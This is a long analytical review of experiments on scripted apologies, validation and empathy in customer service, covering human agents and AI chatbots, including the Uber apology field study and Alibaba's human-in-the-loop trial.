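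Customers who say they dislike scripts may therefore still expect them, and they didn't penalise scripts in the check-in video. Perhaps a general question about scripts brings to mind the worst ones. If so, such surveys are a poor guide to how people react to an ordinary scripted sentence.

### Surface acting

Survey respondents were uniformly negative about surface acting, in which employees display an emotion they don't feel because the job requires it. They reacted well to deep acting, in which employees try to feel the emotion and so are, or seem, sincere. Only a minority, though a substantial one according to Victorino and colleagues, reported having encountered a script delivered sincerely.

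Customers' uniform dislike of surface acting is partly a result of how the question was asked. If an employee pretended well, the customer would have thought him sincere and counted the encounter as a good experience. The survey therefore shows that people dislike pretence they recognise, but not how they respond to pretence they don't notice. Kwortnik and Withiam write that customers will detect surface acting immediately, but a survey of customers can't establish this because they can't report the cases they missed.

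An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding in advance who pretends. In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues put 223 consumers through a simulated service encounter with actors as the employees. A two-by-two design varied how much the actors smiled and whether they used surface or deep acting. The authenticity of the display affected the customers' emotional states, but the amount of smiling did not.

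A scorecard that gave points for smiling would have rewarded the factor that made no detectable difference. This gives some support to critics of presence criteria, and the comparison with a stock apology is fairly close, since a grader can count apologies as easily as smiles. But the authentic employees were also actors displaying warmth on instruction, and customers still responded to it. Telling agents what to express may therefore still work if they can make themselves feel it. With one simulated encounter per customer, the experiment didn't test whether an agent can do that on the fortieth complaint of the day.

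In *Is "Service With a Smile" Enough?* (2005), Grandey, Fisk and colleagues used a video of a hotel check-in, varying how authentic the employee's display was and how well the employee carried out the task. An authentic display made the employee seem friendlier, but it raised satisfaction only when the employee also performed the task well.

Something similar might happen with the double charge. A warm agent who never reverses the payment could seem kind and still leave the customer dissatisfied. If the company asked her afterwards only whether the agent had been friendly, it would record a success. Checking in is fairly pleasant, so the effect might be stronger or weaker with an actual complaint, but this is still a good reason to treat friendliness and satisfaction as separate results.

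Customers also differ in how much the display matters to them. Wang (2017) found that the intensity and authenticity of employees' displays influenced customer loyalty through customers' psychological responses, and that how strongly they did so depended on epistemic motivation, a person's desire to understand a situation thoroughly. The same sentence in the same tone can therefore affect an attentive customer differently from one who is half listening. Someone who suspects that the company is stalling has reason to pay close attention, although loyalty in ordinary service is quite different from anger in a dispute.

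Much of the authenticity in these experiments was presumably visible or audible. The results partly apply to telephone agents, since a caller can hear a flat voice. In a written exchange, the customer can judge only by the wording, the timing and what happens to her money.

### Apologies for unfair offers and for accidents

Experiments on apology usually begin by having one person treat another badly. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004), in *When Social Accounts Backfire*, used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to stop the proposer from keeping 8, and people often reject offers they consider insulting.

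Everyone in this experiment received a low offer. Some got it without comment, some with a polite message, and some with an apology. Participants who received either the polite message or the apology considered the offer more unfair, were less likely to accept it, and did more to punish the other player than participants who received no message.

Skarlicki and colleagues traced the effect to perceived manipulative intent, meaning that recipients thought the message was meant to get them to accept the offer. This is a statistical inference, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to be suspicious, and recipients who were already furious might have found the message manipulative because they were angry. But the explanation fits the situation, because the player who apologised had chosen the offer, could have made a better one, and showed by apologising that he knew it was unfair.

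Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) found that when it was unclear whether harm was intentional, victims punished harmdoers less often if they apologised. But when the harm was clearly intentional, an apology strongly increased punishment.

Together, the two experiments give a fairly clear prediction about stock apologies. "I'm so sorry about this" should help after a double charge, which is normally a mistake, or at least the customer can't tell whether it was deliberate. A cancellation fee imposed by company policy is deliberate, and the same apology may make the customer angrier. So may "I'm so sorry, but we can't refund that", which pairs an apology with a bad offer, much as Skarlicki and colleagues did. Under a presence criterion, an agent earns the point for apologising in all of these cases, so an agent who follows it will apologise even when it would be better not to.

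In the games, the person who apologised had done the harm and stood to gain from being forgiven, whereas a contact-centre agent didn't write the refund policy and may think it absurd. Some customers will see that and take the apology as sympathy from a bystander. Others will treat the agent as the company, in which case the laboratory result should apply more directly. The games can't show how many customers fall into each group.

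Fischbacher and Utikal also found that victims expect an apology and punish if they don't receive one, as Goffman's account and the signalling argument both predict. Harmdoers in the experiment apologised mainly when they feared punishment and when their intentions were hard to infer. So the apologies were partly self-interested, but they still worked, at least when the harm could have been accidental.

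Another of their findings concerns the kind of benefit an apology brings. It changed whether victims punished but not how severely they did so. Average punishment is

average punishment = share of victims who punish × average severity among those who do.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 victims punish someone who hasn't apologised, each taking 4 tokens, for an average of 2 tokens per victim. If an apology leads 20 of them to let the matter go but the other 30 still take 4 tokens each, the average falls to 1.2. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the result. A contact centre mostly hears from customers who have already decided not to let the matter go. If they resemble the 30, an apology on the call will help less than it does on average.

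### Amends

If a bare apology fails because it looks like a tactic, one that requires some sacrifice from the speaker should work better. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) review the evidence and conclude that people consider such costly apologies more sincere. They cite evidence that children of six or seven prefer reparation and find an apology alone insufficient. They also cite work by Jeter and Brannon in which a promise to "make it up" to the victim predicted forgiving behaviour better than six other kinds of response, including statements like "I feel bad" and "I was wrong".

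This favours the refund over the sympathetic sentences, but an employer could add a promise to make amends to the checklist too, and agents with no power to keep it would then say it on every call. The person hearing the promise in the laboratory had not heard it broken before, whereas a customer may have heard it on two earlier calls about the same charge. Based on the signalling argument, we would expect the promise to have less effect each time.

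Szanton and colleagues accurately describe the ultimatum experiment as evidence that apologies without a cost can backfire. But the experiment didn't include a costly apology for comparison, and the polite message without an apology backfired too. The offer was low in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have welcomed an apology with a fair offer. The reply to the double charge that refunds the money and sympathises is that kind of combination, so neither experiment with games counts against it.

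Kirchhoff and colleagues observe in *Apologies; Words of Magic* that people who have been wronged often strongly want an apology but are dissatisfied with the one they get. They cite, among other sources, *Don't Apologize Unless You Mean It* (2004), a laboratory study by Zechmeister, Garcia and colleagues. They also note that some victims reject apologies in general because they don't believe apologising does any good. When a script requires an apology on every call, these people get one too, and an agent can't easily leave it out if the form has no space for exceptions.

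### Validation compared with invalidation

Experiments on validation seem at first to be the best support for the checklist. In a series at Ohio State University, 307 undergraduates spent five minutes thinking and writing about something that had made them intensely angry, then described it aloud to an experimenter, according to Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*. Their stories included trouble with roommates and parents, theft, and unfaithful partners.

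The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either validating or invalidating replies from an experimenter. The validating replies included "Of course you'd be angry about that" and "I hear what you're saying and I understand you feel angry". The invalidating replies included "That doesn't sound like anger" and "Why would that make you so angry?"

Nearly everyone's mood dropped while they wrote or talked about the incident. According to Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way*, participants whose feelings the experimenter validated quickly returned to their starting mood, while the others felt worse as the session continued.

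The validating lines are the kind critics complain about. They came from a script, although a flexible one, and "Of course you'd be angry about that" fits a stolen bicycle as well as an unfaithful partner. If these lines were what restored people's mood, then a sentence generic enough to be acceptable in any situation can also help in all of them, at least the first time someone hears it.

The trouble is with the comparison. Write V for the average mood after validation, I for the average after invalidation, and N for the average among people whose listener says nothing either way. The experiment measures V − I, which has two parts:

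V − I = (V − N) + (N − I).

The difference in mood between people who were validated and people who were invalidated combines the benefit of validation with the harm of invalidation. Suppose that mood on a 100-point scale ends at 60 after validation and 40 after invalidation. If it would have ended at 58 with a neutral listener, validation raised it by 2 points and invalidation lowered it by 18. If it would have ended at 42, validation raised it by 18 points and invalidation lowered it by 2. Researchers need a neutral group to distinguish these two cases.

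The validated participants' return to their starting mood doesn't show that validation helped, because moods recover by themselves. These students had recalled an old grievance for a few minutes at a researcher's request, and many would presumably have felt better once they stopped. Invalidating replies such as "Why would that make you so angry?" could have delayed that recovery.

The two best-known earlier experiments compared validation only with invalidation, so they don't show whether validation is better than a neutral response. In *The Impact of Validating and Invalidating Responses on Emotional Reactivity* (2011), Shenk and Fruzzetti gave people one kind of feedback or the other during a stressful task, and validation led to less negative feeling and lower physiological arousal. In *Painfully Reassuring?* (2012), Linton, Boersma and colleagues used a similar design with a pain test,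 and validated participants tolerated more pain. Physiological measures are useful because participants can't adjust their heart rate to please the experimenter as easily as they can adjust a questionnaire answer, but they don't make up for the lack of a neutral comparison.

Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues (2016), in *The power of invalidating communication*, emphasise the harm of invalidation. They found that invalidating feedback predicted threat-related responses in people's emotions, physiology and behaviour towards others. The claim that invalidation upsets people therefore seems reasonably well supported, but there is much less support for the claim that a validating sentence calms them more than ordinary attentive listening would.

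The experiments support failing an agent on a scorecard for telling a customer she has no reason to be upset. They give much weaker support for failing an agent who doesn't say "I understand how you feel", because leaving out a validating sentence is not the same as invalidating someone. "The second charge was our error. I have refunded it" doesn't mention feelings, but it tells the customer that she was right. None of these experiments compared a validating sentence with a plain admission like this, which is the comparison a company needs to decide what agents should say.

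Reynolds (2020), in *When a friend is upset*, describes work by Xi Tian and colleagues on why some well-meant attempts at comfort seem insensitive. They argue that the important thing is for the friend to feel validated, whether one gives advice or simply listens. This supports judging comfort by its effect on the upset friend. A grader who checks the transcript for a validating sentence would miss someone who made a friend feel validated by listening.

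The Ohio State students were angry with roommates, parents, partners and thieves, and the experimenter was a sympathetic outsider. People can easily accept "Of course you'd be angry" from someone who had no part in the matter. When the company that took their money says it, they may reply that the company should give the money back.

### Anger, satisfaction, forgiveness and sincerity

The experiments differ in what the listener had to be angry about as well as in what the researchers measured.

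| Experiments | Listener's grievance | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted hotel videos | None | Perceived service quality |
| Acted service encounters | None | Customers' emotions, views of the service |
| Ultimatum game | Against the person apologising | Perceived unfairness, acceptance, punishment |
| Recalled anger | Against someone absent | Positive and negative affect, overall mood |
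| Stress and pain tasks | At most, against the experimenter | Negative feeling, arousal, pain tolerance, satisfaction |

No row matches the case of the double-charged customer, whose grievance is against the company and whose agent is not personally at fault. The closest match is probably the ultimatum game when the agent refuses a refund, and recalled anger when the agent is visibly on the customer's side.

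No outcome in the table directly measures de-escalation, though recalled anger comes close. Questionnaires of this type usually measure positive affect, such as interest and enthusiasm, separately from negative affect, because a person can be high or low on both. An improved mood could therefore be misleading, since a customer might feel cheerful again and remain just as angry with the company.

Punishment is an even less direct measure of how people feel. A player may be furious but accept 2 dollars because she wants the money, while another may calmly reject the offer because she thinks such offers should be punished. An apology that makes people less likely to punish is useful to a company worried about bad reviews and cancelled accounts, but the people who receive it may not feel any better.

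Forgiveness has a similar problem, because convention puts some pressure on a person who receives an apology to answer with something like "that's all right". Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that assuming forgiveness must follow an apology can have negative consequences for victims. A recorded call in which the customer gives the conventional answer and hangs up would pass the lenient scorecard item, which requires only that she show no dissatisfaction at the end.

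Perceived sincerity is better treated as a possible cause of the other outcomes than as a benefit in itself. In the ultimatum game, the message seems to have failed because recipients suspected the sender's motives. In the acted encounters, authenticity changed how customers felt. Both results fit poorly with the purest version of Goffman's argument, in which the conventional words work whatever the speaker feels. They fit better with a milder version, in which people let an apology pass without inspecting it unless something gives them a reason to, such as an unfair offer or a visibly bored employee.

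De Cremer, Pillutla and Folmer, in *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (2011), found that people who imagined receiving an apology after unfair treatment valued it more than people who actually received one. Experiments that use written scenarios, and surveys that ask customers whether they would like an apology, will therefore tend to exaggerate how much good an apology does. The ultimatum game, in which the apology did harm, avoids this error because its players had a real offer in front of them.

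## Laboratory experiments on the same words from a machine

A customer is less likely to wonder whether "I'm so sorry" is sincere when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person, because people generally don't expect machines to have feelings. Experiments on supportive messages have found that people rate messages written by AI as more empathic than messages written by people, but rate the same message as less empathic if they believe AI wrote it.

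### Better ratings for the text, worse ratings for the label

Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, found both effects when they reviewed recent studies using meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, people in the reviewed studies often rated AI's replies as more compassionate and supportive, as well as more empathetic.

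*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. It reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 found significantly higher empathy ratings for AI than for human professionals. The two exceptions were in dermatology. The raters included medical students and stand-ins for patients, and most of the studies measured empathy with a single question.

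Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht also relied on outside readers in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). Across four experiments, 556 people read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five online writers whom graduate students and research assistants had ranked as the most compassionate of ten. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

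Readers who didn't know who had written each reply rated GPT-4's replies 0.65 points above the online writers' on a five-point scale of compassion, and 0.83 points above the crisis volunteers'. When readers knew, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.27 and 0.38 points. The crisis volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a short written reply may not have shown them at their best.

Readers in the first three experiments each saw ten GPT-4 replies. If those replies shared the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, they kept their lead in the ratings despite the repetition. But the published averages don't show whether ratings fell between the first reply and the tenth. The ten accounts also described different experiences, and a reader has less reason to mind repeated comfort than someone receiving all of it.

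*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly because it varied the label independently of the real author. In the study, 255 participants read advice labelled as coming from AI, and 245 read advice labelled as coming from a person. Advice actually written by AI scored 4.05 for quality and human advice scored 3.46, a difference of 0.59. Advice with a human label scored 3.91 and advice with an AI label scored 3.60, a difference of 0.31.

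The study found no significant interaction between author and label, so the two effects can roughly be added:

lead of honestly labelled AI = authorship advantage − label penalty = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28.

This is close to the 0.27 that Ovsyannikova and colleagues found for the online writers, although one study measured quality and the other compassion.

### People who receive the message themselves

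People may mark a reply down more for an AI label when the trouble is their own. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues that measured how far people felt heard by the replies they received. AI replies made people feel more heard overall, but this advantage disappeared when recipients believed that AI had responded. When both kinds of reply were accurately labeled, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. The label therefore cancelled the whole advantage of AI authorship, rather than half of it. The two studies also used different human writers, so the difference in results may not come from the contrast between readers and recipients.

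Rubin and colleagues (2025) varied only who was said to have written the replies, all of which came from the same model. According to Live in the Future, the 6,282 participants in their nine studies rated replies as more supportive, and felt more positive emotion, when they thought a person had written them. The finding about emotion is useful here because it concerns how recipients felt as well as how they judged the text.

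*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which every reply came from AI. Recipients rated even the replies labelled as human lower the more they suspected that the supposed writer had used AI to edit them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI, or from a human working with AI. They rated the advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the advice labelled as AI, and they rated the advice with the joint label no higher than the advice labelled as AI alone.

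This matters for contact centres where software drafts the agents' replies, and it may also matter for agents who write their own. If customers have come to associate "I completely understand how frustrating this must be" with chatbots, an agent who types it may lose the benefit of being human. None of these experiments tested that, but the result on suspected editing makes it plausible.

### Rating scales that resemble the checklist

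In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues labelled every reply and asked readers how responsive each one was. The scale covered understanding (including paraphrasing the experience and asking for more), validation (including validating the person's feelings) and caring (including expressing empathy and offering support). GPT-4 scored higher than the crisis volunteers on understanding (3.23 to 2.99), validation (3.54 to 3.24) and caring (3.24 to 2.69). These ratings statistically explained part of its lead in compassion.

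Contact centres score agents on much the same behaviours. GPT-4's higher scores therefore show that it displays these behaviours more visibly than trained volunteers do, at least in writing, and that readers approve, but not that the person in the account would have calmed down faster.

As in the template study, the readers were outsiders with no reason to be upset, whereas a customer who has been charged twice reads "I can hear how frustrated you are" while looking for news of a refund.

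### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) put people in a position closer to that one. In four experiments, participants read a story about a problem with a camera and then went through a simulated chat. The angry version of the story added delays, time on hold and transfers between representatives. Half or more of the participants dealt with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who used "I" and usually had a picture. The others dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center". The chatbot's help was otherwise the same.

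| Story and outcome | Automated centre | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral story, satisfaction (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry story, satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad story, satisfaction (1–5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry story, view of the company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry story, intention to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for the neutral story. Making the chatbot more humanlike lowered satisfaction among people given the angry story but raised it among people given the sad one. People seek support for both anger and sadness, and most studies of empathic messages don't separate the two. The higher ratings for AI comfort may therefore be a poor guide to what an angry customer wants.

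Crolic and colleagues attribute the result to participants' expectations. Before the chat, participants rated how much they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and "say things to calm me down". These expectations averaged 5.50 out of 7 for Jamie and 4.94 for the automated centre. Afterwards, participants rated their performance about equally, at 3.88 and 4.09, so Jamie fell short of expectations by 1.62 points and the automated centre by 0.85.

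In the last experiment, some participants first read a warning that the chatbot was just a bot and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. The warning removed the difference in expectations and, with it, the harm from Jamie's human traits. Solving the problem also seemed to help. When the chatbot answered the customer's question and confirmed the delivery date, the company's rating no longer differed significantly between versions of the chatbot, though the evidence that solving the problem changed the effect of the human traits was marginal (p = 0.07).

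Expectations are a plausible explanation, but the evidence that they matter more to angry people is weak. The test of whether they explained more of the effect in the angry group than in the neutral group was not significant. The neutral group also wasn't always neutral. When Crolic and colleagues asked other people how angry the first pair of stories would make them, the neutral story, about a broken camera, scored 5.46 out of 7 and the angry one 6.06. The stories for the later experiments differed more, with scores of 3.63 for neutral and 5.46 for angry.

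These experiments bear on stock sympathy only indirectly, because Jamie's name, picture and use of "I" are not an apology or an acknowledgement. But "I understand how you feel" also presents the chatbot as someone who can understand, so it could raise hopes in the same way. Wording alone seems to have been a weaker cue than wording with a picture. When Jamie had no picture, the company's rating was 4.69, which was between the ratings for the other two versions and not significantly different from either.

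### "I share your frustration"

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang have tested emotional chatbots more directly, and their results depended on the emotion and its cause. *Bots with Feelings* (2023) reports three laboratory experiments on positive emotion. Cheerfulness from a chatbot improved customers' evaluations less than cheerfulness from a human employee. The researchers found that some of the chatbot's cheerfulness can spread to customers, but it also clashes with their expectation that a machine has no feelings.

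The sessions took place in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. Chatbots that sound emotional are much more familiar now, so the clash may be smaller. Cheerfulness is also the wrong response to a complaint, and people who dislike it might still welcome sympathy.

Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, distinguished empathy for the customer's bad experience from empathy for the chatbot's own failure. The first made the chatbot seem warmer and improved evaluations of the service, while the second made it seem less competent and worsened them. They call this evidence "suggestive", but it implies that "I'm sorry you were charged twice" should help and "I'm sorry, I know it's frustrating that I didn't understand you" should hurt. A checklist item that awards a point for any apology scores both apologies the same.

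The same team's later paper, *Bots with Empathy*, is less encouraging. It contains three experiments, including some with a live chatbot built on a large language model, according to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). When the chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, customers often felt reactance, the resentment people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions, considered the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service.

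If the 2022 result holds, some of these messages should have helped, because the customer's trouble wasn't always the chatbot's fault. Mirroring may explain why they didn't. "I share your frustration" claims a feeling that the customer knows a chatbot can't have, whereas "That's a frustrating thing to find on your statement" describes the situation. Another possible explanation is that when a chatbot names a customer's emotion, she realizes it has been monitoring her. Human agents do this too, but without seeming intrusive. The university's account gives no effect sizes and doesn't compare wordings, so it isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

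A company shouldn't assume that a checklist developed for human staff will suit its chatbot. Customers objected to the speaker, so better wording might not remove the objection.

### A voice assistant that helped

Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues got the opposite result in *No Hard Feelings*. They had 394 people try to resolve a problem by talking to a banking voice assistant. The assistant was either empathic or not, and the conversation either went smoothly or included failures. The empathic version left people more satisfied and less verbally aggressive, and it helped more when there were failures. An analysis of participants' words and tone of voice during failures also found more relief and positivity with the empathic assistant.

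Verbal aggression is an unusually good outcome to measure because de-escalation is supposed to reduce it, and researchers can observe it in the conversation without relying on the customer to report how she felt. It isn't the same as anger, though, because a person can be furious but polite, and an empathic voice may just make people feel that swearing would be rude.

In *No Hard Feelings*, empathy made the assistant seem more like it had a mind, which made it seem more present, and that improved the outcome. This explanation is nearly the reverse of the one Crolic and colleagues give in *Blame the Bot*, which would predict that a chatbot that seems to have a mind will disappoint people when it fails.

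Both explanations could be right. Jamie's picture and name raised expectations before the conversation, and the drop-down menus that followed were unlikely to meet them. The empathic voice assistant impressed people with its replies. Voice may matter too, since a caller can hear concern in the tone even when the words are ordinary. Some caution is needed because one of the four researchers worked at Hume AI, the company whose technology the assistant ran on.

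Another pair of experiments on failing voice assistants supports the same conclusion. In *How should voice assistants be heard?*, Huang and Sénécal studied warm wording and a warm tone in hospitality and report that warmth reduced the effects of the failure. They used questionnaires and also recorded electrodermal activity, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. These changes reflect arousal of any kind, so only the questionnaires can distinguish anger from excitement.

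### Apologies and compensation from machines

Research on service robots suggests that a machine's apology works best when it comes with something of value. According to University of Central Florida's *The New Frontline*, apologies that expressed empathy and explained the mistake worked better when a human helped put things right. Recoveries led mainly by a robot were among the most effective when the apology was economic. On this evidence, the reply to the double charge that says only "I have refunded it" should suit a chatbot better than a human agent.

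Warmth may still help when a company can't or won't pay. Rutsatz (2026, University of Augsburg) describes five experiments on robots that fail in a restaurant. A human-like voice could help customers feel more supported when the restaurant offered no money. The result may not extend to someone who has lost a week's rent money, because accepting that loss is much harder than feeling supported by a robot after a spoiled dinner.

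*The Feeling Skills Gap* comes closest to attributing customers' reactions to formulaic empathy. In its three experiments, customers thought a company cared less about their needs when a voice AI handled the complaint than when a human did. Lower perceived empathy accounted statistically for the AI's effect on satisfaction and loyalty. The difference appeared when the task called for emotional skills but not when it called for analysis. The paper argues that customers recognise AI's emotional displays as formulaic or scripted.

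This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments varied who handled the complaint and what kind of skill it required, not how generic the wording was. If customers objected to the voice AI itself, they might have reacted just as coldly to an original, perfectly fitting sentence from it. The label experiments make this quite likely, since people rate identical text lower once they think a machine wrote it.

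To test the effect of formulaic wording, a researcher would have to keep the speaker the same and change the sentence. Half of the customers could receive "I'm so sorry for the frustration this has caused", and half "I'm sorry we charged you twice in the week your rent was due". Some customers in each group would also need to get a refund. If the specific sentence calms people no better than the generic one, the problem with a chatbot's sympathy is probably that it comes from a chatbot. If the specific sentence helps only with a refund, customers are probably treating it as evidence that the company has dealt with their case.

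### From one message to a whole conversation

The advantage of AI text may also depend on reading a message in isolation. In *The Illusion of Empathy* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that people who had conversed with a partner rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners, even though they rated the quality of the chatbots' conversation higher. This reverses the usual result for single messages.

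Human listeners don't always have an advantage in conversation, though. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants talked about their emotions for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and in other ways, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or to a person. The chance to explain oneself may account for much of the benefit of a long conversation, whoever is listening. A customer explaining the same charge for the third time would probably find it less helpful.

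An invented example shows how a single rating can mislead. Suppose two groups of customers start at 7 out of 10 for anger. One chatbot opens with warm sympathy, and its customers drop to 5. It then repeats the sympathy without fixing anything, and by the third reply their anger has risen to 8. A plainer chatbot brings its customers down to 6, where they stay while it looks up the payment. The sympathetic chatbot would do better by one point in a survey after the first message, but worse by two points in a survey after the third.

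Most of the experiments above would not detect this reversal. Crolic and colleagues used a story to set how angry participants were, then measured satisfaction, opinions of the company or intentions to buy. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so a researcher can learn something from measuring anger only at the end. Measuring it before and after each reply would also show whether the sympathy stopped working, and whether it worked only on people who were mildly annoyed at first.

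Customers who leave early also distort the results, because a questionnaire at the end misses them. Suppose that 30 of 100 customers quit at an anger level of 9 and the other 70 finish at 4. The questionnaire would give an average of 4, but the average for all 100 is 5.5. Crolic and colleagues found a sign of this problem in 461,689 chats with a phone company's chatbot. Customers rated only about 7.5 per cent of the chats, and those who used more angry words were slightly less likely to leave a rating.

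## Field experiments and recorded calls

Companies can also vary what they send to real customers and see what those customers do next. Purchase records cover every customer, including those who would never fill in a questionnaire. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) used such records to test apologies on 1.5 million Uber riders after late trips. A $5 coupon raised later spending slightly, but the researchers detected no added effect from the apologies.

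### Uber's late trips

The experiment ran for several months in 2017 in six of Uber's largest American markets. A trip counted as late if it was among the worst 5 per cent in its city for overrunning the app's first estimate, which generally meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes late. Uber emailed riders an hour after a late trip, except for a control group that got nothing.

The researchers tested four message conditions, each with and without a $5 coupon, making eight groups. One condition had no apology. The basic apology began "Oh no!" and told riders that Uber knew the delay was not OK. The status apology admitted a mistake ("that's our fault"). The commitment apology told riders that Uber was working hard to give them arrival times they could count on.

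The table gives the approximate percentage change in spending compared with the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons that riders used.

| Message | No coupon, 7 days | No coupon, 84 days | $5 coupon, 7 days | $5 coupon, 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | – | – | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Basic | +0.7 | −0.9 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Status | +0.6 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Commitment | −0.2 | −1.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

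Only two of the fourteen figures are significant at the 5 per cent level. Both are seven-day results with a coupon, one with the basic apology and one with no apology, so the coupon did as well alone as with sympathetic words. The gain is small compared with the damage. An earlier analysis found that riders with very late trips later spent 5 to 10 per cent less than similar riders who arrived on time. But the extra spending more than covered the cost of the coupons.

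All three apologies without a coupon have negative estimated effects after 84 days. Halperin and colleagues report that the pooled effect is significantly negative by then, although none of the three estimates is significant on its own. This is weak evidence that words alone can do harm.

Riders seem to have taken the coupon partly as amends, not only as a discount. The researchers looked at another Uber experiment, which sent $5 coupons at random times, and found that those coupons did significantly worse than coupons sent after a late trip. In an independent experiment at Via, another ride-hailing company, $5 raised net spending after a bad ride but not at a random time. The Uber comparison is rough, though, because riders could use the random coupon several times in a week, and each use lowered their net spending.

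The theory behind the experiment also predicts that an apology helps least after a moderate delay. A short delay could happen to any company and a very long one suggests a storm or a blocked road, so riders are most likely to blame Uber for a moderate delay. The results followed this pattern, but the pattern was statistically clear only for apologies with a coupon.

The experiment is good evidence against sending apologetic emails in the hope of raising sales. It is weaker evidence about stock sympathy, partly because only about 30 per cent of recipients opened the emails. If an unopened email has no effect, then

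effect on people who open it = average effect / 0.3.

The basic apology's average effect after seven days was 0.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to +1.9. For people who opened the email, this becomes anything from a loss of about 1.6 per cent to a gain of about 6 per cent. A modest benefit to readers could therefore have escaped notice even with 1.5 million riders. (The subject lines carried some of the apology, so the real dilution was probably smaller.)

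The emails also left out much of what is on a contact-centre checklist. None of the wording Halperin and colleagues quote includes "sorry". They chose not to test an apology that recognises the customer's hurt, because they thought empathy would be too difficult for a company to communicate by email. They also didn't measure anger, so they count a rider who didn't mind a 12-minute delay the same as one who missed a flight.

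Abeler and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on an auction website, where an apology did more than money to improve customers' ratings of a seller. Halperin and colleagues suggest that this was because customers lose almost nothing by changing a rating. The seller also offered the money in exchange for a better rating, which may have looked like a bribe. In the version of the Uber study published in *The Economic Journal*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) still concluded that money was more effective than words.

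### Second and third apologies

Signalling theory predicts that apologies lose their effect with repetition, while ritual theory predicts that they keep it. Part of the Uber experiment tested this with riders from the commitment group. When these riders had a second late trip, Uber apologised again to half of them. If riders with two apologies then had a third late trip, half of them got a third apology. The riders in each comparison had had the same number of late trips, and only the number of apologies differed.

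The first apology with a coupon raised spending over the following week by about 2 per cent. The second made no significant difference. After the third, riders spent significantly less and took significantly fewer rides than riders who had the same three late trips but only two apologies. Repeated apologies without a coupon had no significant effect.

Halperin and colleagues think that riders took the apology as a promise of better service, which the next late trip broke. The wording of the commitment message fits this explanation, since it comes close to a promise of punctuality. "I'm so sorry about this" contains no promise, so it may lose its effect more slowly or not at all.

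The result doesn't settle the dispute between signalling and ritual, because the words alone had no measurable effect that could fade with repetition. The apology that stopped working came with a $5 coupon. By the third late trip, riders may have concluded that Uber would rather hand out coupons than fix its estimates. A company that answers a third complaint about the same double charge with another apology and voucher risks giving its customers a similar impression.

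### Templated sympathy at Alibaba

Uber sent the same email to every rider in a group, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, could examine what individual workers wrote to individual customers. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao into two groups. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled some routine chats, while those in the other handled every chat themselves. The study covered 680,676 chats. Alibaba didn't randomise how sympathetic the workers were, so the study's findings about empathy are only correlations.

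On the routine chats, customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when workers supervised the AI agent. The agent handed a chat to its supervisor when software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities or signs that the customer was frustrated. Supervisors could also step in unprompted.

For 7,541 of these chats, Wang and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in what the workers wrote after taking over. A score of 1 meant a mechanical response, 2 meant general or templated empathy, and 3 meant empathy tailored to the case. They instructed the model not to count a standard apology alone as high empathy, so the scale avoids the main weakness of a presence criterion. On a sample of about 500 chats, the model's scores matched those of human annotators 95 per cent of the time.

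The table covers the 7,195 chats that the researchers could match with similar ones handled entirely by people. The last column gives the difference in customer ratings between the two groups.

| Why a worker took over | Empathy (1–3) | Solutions (1–3) | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 1.73 | 1.86 | −0.01 |
| Worker chose to step in | 1.69 | 1.86 | −0.52 |
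| Software detected frustration | 1.71 | 1.71 | −0.93 |

The average of 1.71 for frustrated customers means that at least 29 per cent of them got a mechanical response. The share is exactly 29 per cent if nobody got a tailored response, and each tailored response requires one more mechanical response to keep the average the same.

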